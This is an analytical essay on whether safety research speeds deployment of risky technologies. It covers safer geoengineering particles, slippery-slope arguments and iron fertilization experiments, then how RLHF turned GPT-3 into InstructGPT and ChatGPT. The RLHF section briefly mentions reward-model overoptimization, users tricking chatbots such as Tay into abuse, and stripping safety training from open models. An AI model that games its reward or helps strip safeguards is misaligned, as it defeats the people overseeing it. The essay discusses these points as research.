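Safety is central to how Stardust presents itself. Yedvab told Politico that investors were backing the idea that the world needs "a safe and responsible and controlled option for sunlight reflection". Waxman and colleagues tell governments that solar geoengineering may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades, and that they should weigh its risks against those of a hotter planet. That comparison is reasonable, but the proposed requirements don't limit how much rainfall may change in any particular country, so a system could meet them all and still worsen droughts in some countries. The requirements do limit the imbalance in cooling between the two hemispheres, which should reduce shifts in the tropical rain belts, and they require operators to be able to adjust the cooling.

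The company's latest argument is that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision on solar geoengineering would need, though the world hasn't decided whether to use the technology. Kushnir (2026) made this argument in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, written for the legal site Lawfare in December with Spector, Yahav and the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman. Three of the four work for the company, which makes such particles, and one is its co-founder. Better measurements could lead a government to reject deployment as well as to go ahead, but a government that accepted the argument would have a reason to pay for engineered particles before deciding.

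Labels would help with disputes over control because they could show who broke an agreement, but they couldn't settle how much cooling countries should agree on. In their May paper, Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that measurement isn't enough, citing the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Its monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests, yet the treaty has never come into force.

### Less harm, or one less reason to hold back?

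Supporters of safer particles can argue that somebody may deploy aerosols even if safer ones are not developed. A powerful country suffering from heat waves or failed harvests might decide not to wait for international agreement. If so, it would be better to have a particle that spares the ozone layer.

This argument works only if that country chooses the safer particle. A government in a hurry could well prefer sulfate, which is cheaper and much better understood. Stardust is also seeking patents, which could keep others from using its particles or raise the price. The argument is stronger if the new particle becomes cheap and widely available, or if other countries require its use as a condition of tolerating the program.

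The opposing worry is that a safer particle removes the objection that kept governments from considering geoengineering at all. Even a much safer particle could then raise the expected harm, because deployment becomes more likely and the other risks remain. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose that the particle causes 40 percent of the harm from a sulfate program and that a new one eliminates three-quarters of that. Deployment would then do only 30 percent less harm. The expected harm would still fall if the chance of deployment rose from 10 to 13 percent, but it would increase by 5 percent if the chance rose to 15 percent.

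That calculation leaves out the benefits. If a careful program would prevent more harm from heat and rising seas than it caused, making deployment more likely would be good. The worry is justified only if governments are right to hold back, or if a safety claim leads them to act with too little care.

It also assumes that ozone loss and heating are what hold them back. Critics' objections to Stardust suggest otherwise. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law called solar geoengineering inherently unpredictable. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network said that no country, let alone a company, has the authority to change how much sunlight the whole world receives. María Inés Carabajal, an anthropologist who studies geoengineering in Latin America, objected to a for-profit company working without independent assessment. A harmless particle would resolve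 none of these objections, so well-informed governments probably wouldn't change course just because the particle got better. The greater danger is that officials will hear that a particle is safe and conclude that the whole program is safe.

### What would count as evidence

The order of events would help tell these possibilities apart. The research reduced harm if a government already planned to use sulfate and switched to a safer particle, but it removed a barrier if the government had refused because of ozone loss and changed its mind after new results. Public statements alone wouldn't settle this, since governments like to cite safety for decisions made on other grounds. Internal documents from before the results came out would be more convincing.

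Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, since interest in geoengineering is likely to grow as the planet warms, with or without new particles. They could compare governments that had objected mainly to ozone loss with those that had objected mainly to the lack of international control. If only the first group became more willing to support geoengineering after favorable findings about the new particles, safety research would be the likely reason.

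A survey experiment could test the effect on beliefs more quickly. Researchers would describe the same cooling program to officials, changing only whether it used sulfate or a safer particle. They would then ask whether the officials supported the program and how dangerous it would be to stop it suddenly. If officials thought the safer particle made termination shock less likely, they would be overestimating its safety.

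The calcite research already offers a little evidence. After the hopeful 2016 model, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said calcite's advantages were all the more reason to "get moving" with experiments in the stratosphere. After the disappointing laboratory result, Keith said it showed why field experiments were so important. Scientists called for outdoor tests after both good and bad news about safety, so the safety findings probably weren't what drove those calls. But these scientists already favored experiments, and they were asking for research, not deployment. Governments may react differently when a company offers them a finished product.

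## The argument that geoengineering research leads to deployment

Many critics of geoengineering think that research, including the outdoor tests that scientists wanted for calcite, tends to lead to deployment. Their slippery slope argument goes like this:

1. Research into geoengineering makes deployment substantially more likely.
2. The resulting deployment would be morally objectionable.
3. So governments should stop or limit the research.

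The argument applies to research that assesses risks as well as research that reduces them. It counts even against a laboratory study of ozone chemistry that can't hurt anyone directly, because the harm comes later, through the people and institutions the research supports.

In *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, Andow (2023) lists reasons earlier writers gave for expecting geoengineering research to lead to deployment. Dale Jamieson blamed a culture that develops whatever it can, and scientists who want their projects to continue. Stephen Gardiner added that people like to justify money they have already spent, and that starting research usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. Albert Lin argued that even very basic and safe research creates a group of scientists who will lobby for deployment.

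Stelzer and Schäfer, in *The Slippery Slope(s) in Climate Engineering Research*, distinguish the argument that research leads to deployment from the worry that it weakens emissions cuts. The distinction matters because evidence about emissions cuts does little to show whether anyone will deploy aerosols.

### Callies's objections

The philosopher Daniel Callies rejects the argument as a reason to stop research. In his summary for a general audience, *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), he gives two examples of research that did not lead to use. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and some of the rest fail because a regulator judges them unsafe. South Africa spent decades on nuclear weapons research and built a working bomb, then ended the program and dismantled what it had made.

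These examples refute some critics' claim that research inevitably leads to deployment, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that research makes deployment substantially more likely. No new drug reaches patients without research, so research raises a compound's chances above zero, even if most compounds fail. The drug example also depends on regulators with the power to refuse, and Callies noted that no regulatory body oversaw geoengineering research.

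His objection to the moral premise is stronger. Most people would agree that there are serious moral reasons against injecting aerosols into the stratosphere, such as the possible side effects. But giving up research would be justified only if those reasons were decisive, meaning that they outweighed everything in favor of deployment. Callies thinks they are decisive today, because scientists know so little about the effects. Whether they remain so depends on what the effects turn out to be and how bad climate change gets, and more research may be the only way to learn the effects.

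He still takes the worry seriously enough to want safeguards. In the abstract of his journal article, *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research* (2019), he concludes that the argument can't support a moratorium but does show the need for regulation. He suggests three measures:

- A regulator could approve or refuse each move from the laboratory to field trials and from there to small-scale deployment. The World Health Organization recommended such a system for genetically modified mosquitoes. The rules could demand a simple majority of the regulator's panel, a larger one or unanimity.
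- A "blue team" could work out the best way to deploy the technology while a "red team" looks for faults in its work, an idea from David Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan.
- The public could have an official part in decisions, as a check on insiders who fail to stop research when they should. Callies considers this the most important of the three.

All three apply to the people doing the research, so none would bind a foreign government that reads the published results and builds its own program.

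### Andow's reply

James Andow thinks Callies answers a weaker argument than the one worth discussing. Andow's worry is that the process leading from research to a decision on deployment won't respond properly to moral reasons against going ahead. For example, research might find a serious danger, and the program might continue anyway. That could happen even if deployment is far from certain.

He then restates the argument as a precautionary one. There is a "credible threat" that a serious, unregulated research program will create this kind of momentum and end in catastrophe. A credible threat of catastrophe calls for precautions, including not doing what poses the threat. So nobody should set up such a program without regulation that can control the momentum.

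Andow's argument has a lower standard of proof than Callies's because it asks only whether the threat of a slippery slope is credible. Callies asks whether research will lead to deployment and whether deployment would be wrong all things considered, and nobody can answer either question. Andow criticizes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 report, which found "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. He argues that it should have assessed whether there was a credible threat of one.

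In practice the two philosophers' positions are fairly close, since both want regulation. They differ mainly on the order of events. Under Andow's conclusion, a serious program would have to wait until effective regulation is possible. He doesn't defend the precautionary principle or claim that the threat is credible. He says the threat's credibility depends a lot on the kind of research.

He also doesn't define "credible". If any story without a contradiction counts, the principle would forbid nearly all research on powerful technologies. A reasonable standard would require evidence that some form of deployment could be catastrophic and that those in charge would ignore bad news. The first is easy to support for aerosols because of termination shock. Evidence for the second might be that an agency had settled on its conclusion in advance, as some Atomic Energy Commission officials had when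 they planned WASH-1400, or that a sponsor would lose its investment if the results were unfavorable. By this standard, the threat is more credible for a company such as Stardust than for the Harvard group, which published the results that undermined its own particle.

### Would precaution forbid looking for dangers?

Research that might reveal a danger can make deployment more likely if it finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a particle has a severe hidden flaw, and a 5 percent chance that some government will deploy it without further research. The chance that a government will deploy a flawed particle without further research is then 2.5 percent.

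Now suppose scientists study the particle. If they find no flaw, the chance of deployment rises to 20 percent, and if they find one, it drops to 1 percent.

| How well the research works | Chance that anyone deploys the particle | Chance that anyone deploys a flawed particle |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 5% | 2.5% |
| Always finds the flaw | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Finds the flaw 70 percent of the time | 13.4% | 3.4% |
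| Always finds the flaw, but governments ignore the finding | 20% | 10% |

If research always finds the flaw, it doubles the chance of deployment but still cuts the chance of a disaster by four-fifths. It has to find the flaw about 79 percent of the time to do more good than harm. The last row shows the case Andow fears, where research is worse than no research because favorable and unfavorable findings lead to the same decision.

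So a higher overall chance of deployment isn't enough to condemn the research, unless one thinks it would be wrong to deploy even a flawless particle. Critics who deny that any country has the authority to deploy one would think so.

Parson, who helped propose the red team, thinks precaution does not support blocking research. In Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, he describes a double bind. Learning how likely the feared political consequences are requires research and governance planning, but opponents say these same activities cause the danger. He would accept extreme precaution only if an activity poses a significant risk of severe harm, nothing short of stopping it would reduce that risk, and the alternative is known to be acceptable. In his view, aerosol research fails all three conditions. Without the research, a government might still deploy aerosols in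 a climate emergency, knowing less about their effects.

That last possibility is also a credible threat, so a precautionary principle could require governments both to stop the research and to carry it out. Andow partly avoids this conflict by allowing research under effective regulation. But Parson warns that some proposed conditions, such as a binding international agreement before any research begins, would delay research so long that they amount to a ban.

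It may be better to judge experiments by what researchers can learn from them. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, separate experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models from feasibility tests, such as checking how high a plane can fly. Releasing a little sulfate to see how droplets form belongs to the first group. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. A test of whether a nozzle can spray salt particles of a certain size is about feasibility, but modelers can also use the result to decide which sizes to simulate.

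The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to field trials planned by a British government agency in a 2025 letter to The Guardian, which O'Loughlin and Visioni quote. They argued that even small trials risk developing technology that someone else might use on a large scale. This concern applies much more to feasibility tests than to measurements of droplets. It also applies to research on safer particles, because that research produces something a government could deploy.

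### Five ways research could lead to deployment

Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, sorts the processes called "momentum" into five types. Research can improve a technology's price and performance and make people reluctant to abandon what they have paid for; make the technology seem normal and legitimate; shift power toward those who favor it; create hype; or develop it bit by bit until it is ready. Tang considers these processes unlikely at present but thinks the future is too uncertain to rule them out. He also distinguishes them from lock-in, the state in which a technology has become entrenched, though they can lead to it.

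Research on safer particles could set off all five. Normalization is most closely tied to safety, because officials may start to treat aerosols as an ordinary policy option once the ozone objection weakens. Hype can work in the same way if a company's claims go beyond its data. But investors would want a return on a cheaper particle as much as on a safer one, and a company selling either would gain influence if governments became its customers. Step-by-step development also happens with any material that engineers learn to make and spray in larger amounts. So even if safer-particle research led to deployment, the improvement in safety might not be the reason.

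Risk assessment has fewer of these effects. A laboratory that measures how fast a gas reacts with a surface creates no product and needs little money, though it may still help make the subject respectable.

### What the iron experiments found

Ocean iron fertilization is the best available test of whether geoengineering research leads to deployment, because scientists did a lot of outdoor research on it and more than fifteen years have passed since. The oceanographer John Martin helped to launch the idea in 1988. Large parts of the ocean contain plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron for algae to grow well. Adding iron produces an algal bloom, which takes up carbon dioxide. Some of the dead algae sink, and if their carbon gets deep enough, it stays out of the air for centuries.

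*The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 major iron fertilization experiments carried out between 1993 and 2009. In each, a ship released between 350 and 4,000 kilograms of iron, as dissolved iron sulfate, into its propeller wash over a patch of at most about 300 square kilometers. The experiments lasted 10 to 40 days. Their main aim was to find out whether a lack of iron was limiting the growth of algae. It was, and blooms appeared within days, usually of glass-shelled algae called diatoms.

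The experiments showed much less about storage. Carbon has to sink 500 to 1,000 meters to stay down for a century or more. Researchers saw carbon leaving the surface layer in at least five experiments, but they had adequate instruments at greater depth in only one, which gave some sign of carbon sinking fast and far. Many teams kept adding iron to make the bloom bigger and had to leave before most of it had died and sunk. In the open ocean, about 10 percent of sinking carbon reaches the necessary depth on average, but the share can be five or more times higher after a diatom bloom.

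The added iron also worked less efficiently than natural iron. Going by the ratios that Buesseler and colleagues report, each ton of iron in the experiments sent roughly 200 to 1,700 tons of carbon downward. Around islands that naturally fertilize the sea, the figure was as high as 37,000 tons. More than three-quarters of the added iron was quickly lost, which probably explains much of the difference.

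Side effects were small at this scale. Decaying algae release nitrous oxide and methane, which would cancel about 10 percent or less of the climate benefit. Some diatoms make a nerve poison, domoic acid, but the two teams that looked for it in the sea couldn't detect any. The greater worry is the effect over decades, which short experiments on small patches couldn't test. Algae in a fertilized area use up nutrients that would have fed life elsewhere. In one model, large-scale fertilization reduced marine life off South America by 5 percent by 2100, on top of a 15 percent decline from climate change.

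### How governments responded

The main international law on ocean fertilization is the London Convention of 1972, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, together with a stricter protocol from 1996. In October 2008 the parties agreed, in a non-binding decision, that countries should not allow ocean fertilization except for legitimate scientific research. They judged that too little was known about its effectiveness and environmental effects to justify anything else. In 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing proposed experiments. *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* (Murthy and Webb, 2026) applies this framework to a current plan.

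In 2013 the parties to the protocol approved an amendment that would make the rule binding and let them extend it to other kinds of marine geoengineering. Two-thirds of them must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and only a handful had done so by 2023.

Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, argue that research on iron fertilization made its use less likely. Critics had warned of a slippery slope, but the experiments raised doubts about effectiveness and side effects, major policy reports became less favorable, and funding went to other methods. Among experts who favored a mix of carbon removal methods, fewer than 10 percent wanted to include iron fertilization. Bodansky and Parker add that if opponents had kept the work in the laboratory, nobody would have tested the claims made for it, and a desperate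 government might have tried it on a large scale.

They are right that no large-scale deployment followed, but research findings were only one cause of the restrictions. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, announced plans to fertilize the Pacific near the Galápagos and sell carbon credits, and the treaty's scientific advisers issued a warning that June. The company gave up for lack of money in early 2008, months before the parties agreed on their rule. In 2012 a Canadian venture put about 100 tons of iron sulfate into the sea off British Columbia, hoping to increase salmon catches and earn carbon credits. The amendment followed in 2013.

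These episodes give the causal premise some support. The experiments had shown that iron reliably produces a bloom, and this probably encouraged the companies, which went ahead without waiting to learn whether the carbon stayed down. The Canadian release used several times as much iron as any of the 13 experiments. Years of doubt among scientists hadn't prevented this small deployment. A shortage of money, along with public and legal opposition, kept such attempts small.

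Opposition also slowed research, even though the 2008 rule allowed it. In early 2009, the German government suspended the last of the experiments until reviewers had checked its safety and legality. Buesseler and colleagues show that many supporters of the method stayed interested, which suggests that bad results alone didn't end the work.

Later events have weakened Bodansky and Parker's other example. After a 2009 Royal Society report, Britain commissioned three solar geoengineering projects, which it didn't renew when they ended in 2014. But by 2025, a British agency was planning the field trials that Pierrehumbert and Mann objected to. British emissions fell by more than 30 percent after the report, but that is relevant to whether research discourages emissions cuts, not to whether it leads to deployment.

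### The return of iron fertilization

Buesseler and colleagues argue that the old experiments were never designed to judge iron fertilization as a way to remove carbon, so they can't have shown that it fails. They want a much larger trial in the northeast Pacific, with 10 to 50 tons of iron spread over roughly 1,000 square kilometers and monitored for three to six months or longer. The World Resources Institute's *How Marine Carbon Removal Is Governed in the High Seas* gave 2026 as the earliest date for the trial, while slides from the group behind the plan, posted on the National Academies website, indicate 2027 or 2028. The group plans to apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency for a permit.

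Interest has spread beyond this group. Ocean Visions, a nonprofit that helped fund several of Buesseler's coauthors, published a report finding strong evidence that algae-based methods could contribute to carbon removal, though with major uncertainties about effectiveness and side effects. On 25 September 2026 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where Buesseler works, announced an international coalition with shared principles for iron research. Opponents at Geoengineering Monitor say the method is gathering momentum.

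This looks a little like what Jamieson and Lin predicted, since scientists whose results were inconclusive have asked for bigger experiments, with the support of an organization that promotes the field. But a field that can go more than fifteen years without a large experiment can't have very strong momentum. The revival also has an obvious outside cause. Governments and investors have put billions of dollars into carbon removal because emissions haven't fallen fast enough, and they would probably have looked at iron again whatever the old experiments had found.

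The group, Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, writes on its *Our Work* page that it does not advocate large-scale deployment. Its plan lists reasons to stop, including low oxygen, toxic algae and a failure to measure how much carbon sinks. These resemble Callies's approval stages, but the researchers would mostly apply them to their own trial, and nothing in the list would stop a company from using the results. Buesseler and colleagues note that iron is so cheap that the barrier to deployment is low "with or without good science". If so, stopping the research would do little to prevent deployment, and companies would know less about the harm they might cause.

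### Why safer particles are a different case

The iron experiments mostly tested whether a method works, and a disappointing result in such a test weakens the case for deployment. Aerosol research is unlikely to disappoint in that way, because volcanic eruptions have already shown that sulfate cools the planet. Bodansky and Parker accept that research could show aerosol injection to be feasible and safe.

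Research on safer particles goes further than testing because it aims to remove the hazards that a test might reveal. If it succeeds, it removes one objection to deployment, but if it fails, as it did with calcite's effect on ozone, the case for deployment is roughly unchanged. The 13 iron fertilization experiments can't show how governments would respond to losing an objection, because none of them aimed to make fertilization less harmful.

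Later iron trials might provide evidence that reducing risks leads to deployment. If the Pacific trial goes well, Buesseler and colleagues want to use the findings to reduce side effects and costs, and they expect the results to help commercial operators work safely. Any commercial expansion that followed would be evidence of this only if companies began to fertilize waters they had avoided because of the side effects, and not just because the price had dropped.

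## How human feedback training turned language models into products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model toward the outputs that people prefer. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals developed its modern form in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Nobody has yet deployed the safer particles proposed for solar geoengineering, but RLHF was part of a product that tens of millions of people were using within months of its launch. There is good evidence that RLHF made language models more useful, but its contribution to ChatGPT's success is harder to measure because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

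### Why a text predictor is hard to sell

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word. Developers show it an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Such a model continues a piece of text in a likely way, which may not be what the user wanted. Given an exam question, for example, it might produce another question instead of an answer, because the text after an exam question on a web page could easily be another exam question.

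*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples chosen to illustrate the problem. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. When a user asked what a list in some code was for, the model produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it answered correctly in about half of other attempts. Skilled users could get better results by putting a few solved examples before their question, so that an answer became the natural continuation. Programmers would put up with this extra work, but most other people wouldn't.

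The output could also be false or abusive. Given a prompt asking what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 generated the claim that pumpkins are strong magnets. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar recall in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to produce offensive stereotypes. They think such output was the main barrier to selling chatbots to the public, since GPT-3 could already write a passable homework essay.

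### The three steps of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers.

First, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

The second step was comparisons. Labelers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For each pair, training tries to reduce

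loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the labeler prefers the first answer.

Suppose a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, but the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. The difference is −1, so the model gives A only a 27 percent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.31. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. If A later scores 2.5 and B 0.5, the probability is 88 percent and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

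The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, which made the process cheap. But the scores were only a rough guide to what people like. Labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and reward models predicted about 70 percent of the choices of labelers whose data was not used to train them. A model trained long enough against an imperfect score will produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

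To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

total reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability / old probability)

With β set to 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but has become 1,000 times as likely as before loses 0.69 points, leaving 1.31. An answer that scores 1.5 and is as likely as before loses nothing, so it has the higher final score.

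### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

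The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, connected their work to concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours. They also argued that many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that overcoming this would let people use reinforcement learning for far more things. The method therefore had a commercial use from the beginning, whatever its developers' main motive was.

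Two years later OpenAI applied human feedback training to a language model. Its paper, *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*, gives the motive as bringing "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'". The labelers' preferences differed from the researchers'. OpenAI asked labelers to judge summaries only on accuracy. They favored summaries that copied whole sentences, and the model learned to copy.

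In January 2021, OpenAI began offering developers an early version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations. A year later it made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid service through which developers build language models into their own software. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

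### What InstructGPT did better and worse

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A second group of labelers, who did not produce any of the training data, had much the same preferences.

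The models also became more truthful. On tasks such as summarizing, where the model must use only the information in a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

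The results for toxicity were weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request there was no difference, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it follow harmful ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could make the models easier to misuse.

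RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training recovered most of the lost performance. OpenAI wanted the tax to be low because developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes their models worse at things people care about. A safety method that has to meet this requirement is unlikely to hold back sales and may well increase them.

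Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2 percent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI thought this was too little training to teach the model much, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

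### More useful, or less embarrassing?

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. This definition combines usefulness, which people will pay for, with a lower risk of embarrassment, which makes a company more willing to release the model under its own name.

Most of the evidence from InstructGPT concerns usefulness. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness, even when a request might be harmful. They asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Sexual content, violent content and encouragement of abuse were about as rare in InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts as in GPT-3's.

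Developers who used GPT-3 had already accepted its risks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to prompts those developers had written for GPT-3. For these developers, RLHF was mainly an improvement in performance. The miners' safety lamp, by contrast, gave less light than a candle, so miners had little reason to want it apart from safety.

For products aimed at the general public, it mattered more that RLHF made chatbots less likely to embarrass the companies that released them. In December 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that when a company released a chatbot, journalists would usually trick it into saying something racist, and the company would either withdraw it or promise to do better. RLHF made such tricks harder. Narayanan and colleagues say it has largely solved the problem of chatbots insulting unsuspecting users, because anyone who wants an offensive answer now has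 to work to get one. They think companies can therefore fairly disclaim some of the responsibility.

That protects users as well as the company's reputation. It does much less against deliberate misuse, since someone with a small budget can remove the safety training from a model that is free to download. Reducing one fault through RLHF can also make another worse. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that penalizing unhelpful answers may produce more false ones, and penalizing false answers may produce more offensive ones.

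### Tay, Galactica and the decision to release ChatGPT

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the messages people sent it. Within a day, users had gotten it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down and apologized. Meta had a similar failure with Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022. The model produced biased nonsense and false research, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days.

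ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that the team saw it as a risky bet, knew of no successful chatbot to learn from, and worried more after what happened to Galactica. Their fear of a public failure didn't stop the launch.

Narayanan and colleagues use Galactica to show how much difference RLHF made. The comparison is suggestive, but the launches of Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT also differed in other ways. Tay's main weakness was that it learned directly from strangers, which a chatbot can avoid without RLHF. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for science, where invented findings are among the worst faults. ChatGPT invented things too, but OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and warned at launch that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". People probably forgave mistakes in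 a free experiment that they would not have forgiven in a reference work.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who built ChatGPT about why they thought it was safe to release. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that InstructGPT and similar models were already available, so ChatGPT should be ready to release if it did better than they did on factual accuracy and other safety issues. Limited tests suggested that it did. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the underlying model was already known to be safe enough, and that training on human preferences had also taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests.

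This is direct evidence that RLHF helped justify the release, but RLHF wasn't the whole justification. OpenAI had been selling similar models to developers for almost a year, and that experience had already lowered the barrier to release.

Schulman's standard also covers only the risk per use. OpenAI was moving from a service for developers to a free website for anyone, so the total number of false answers could rise even if each answer was more reliable. But the team expected a modest research preview, and nobody there predicted how many people would use it.

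### How much of ChatGPT's success did RLHF cause?

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports more than 30 million at about the same time, based on two people who had seen the data. Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million. Microsoft soon made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into its Office software and its search engine, Bing.

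These first few months are the best period for judging the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT's later growth also reflects much more capable models and many new features.

The free chat page clearly mattered. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. Schulman said that ChatGPT did not score much higher on standard tests but was easier to use. Developers could buy models trained on human feedback throughout that year without a mass market appearing, so the training alone wasn't enough to create one. Leike still gave alignment some of the credit, because ChatGPT talked in dialogue and tried to be helpful.

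The training data had changed too. For ChatGPT, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said the conversations had a big positive effect. Because the conversations were demonstrations, the model learned from them in the supervised step, before reinforcement learning.

It's also possible that supervised fine-tuning would have been enough. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a well-written prompt. The full procedure did better still, winning about 73 percent of comparisons with the supervised model. But OpenAI didn't always use the full procedure in its products. The LessWrong forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cites OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002, a model the company sold in 2022. OpenAI trained it without reinforcement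 learning, using supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF and came out two days before ChatGPT. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two by having them classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four solved examples, the newer model was slightly worse, at 87.2 percent accuracy versus 91.6. When the prompt had no examples, its accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's. RLHF therefore seems to have helped most when people asked for what they wanted without giving examples, as nearly everyone does with a chatbot.

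Scale AI supplied the human feedback for the newer model and had an interest in making it look good. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so RLHF may not account for all of the improvement.

A better base model is another possible cause. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022 and improved on GPT-3. But developers had access to GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out, so the better model can't explain the sudden rush of users, though it may well explain why they stayed.

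When Heaven asked what had made ChatGPT spread so fast, Leike answered, "We don't know." The free website is the best explanation for why it spread when it did. The evidence suggests that ChatGPT also needed some training on human demonstrations or ratings, because a raw text predictor would have confused most visitors. Reinforcement learning made the product better and probably safer to release, but it may not have been essential. A proper test would have given some visitors the same chat page with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and nobody is known to have run one. The case against RLHF research is weaker if that simpler method would have produced much the same chatbot.

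### What human feedback does now

The *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the steps that developers add after the initial training on text have changed since 2022. InstructGPT's three steps were the standard recipe through 2023. By 2024, developers who published their methods were adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. Companies that kept their methods private were using many rounds of RLHF. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the center of its training. Some developers now train many specialist models and merge them into one.

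People are often poor judges of difficult work, which is a serious weakness of human feedback that checkable answers avoid. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people evaluating summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. People also tend to give higher ratings to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right, but a confident explanation doesn't affect the result of a test that runs the code.

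But no such test exists for whether a reply is tactful or a refusal is reasonable, so developers still need judgments about which answer is better. Some come from people, and some come from other AI models that compare answers against written principles, a method called AI feedback. AI feedback costs less than hiring labelers, but people still have to write the principles and check that the model applies them sensibly.

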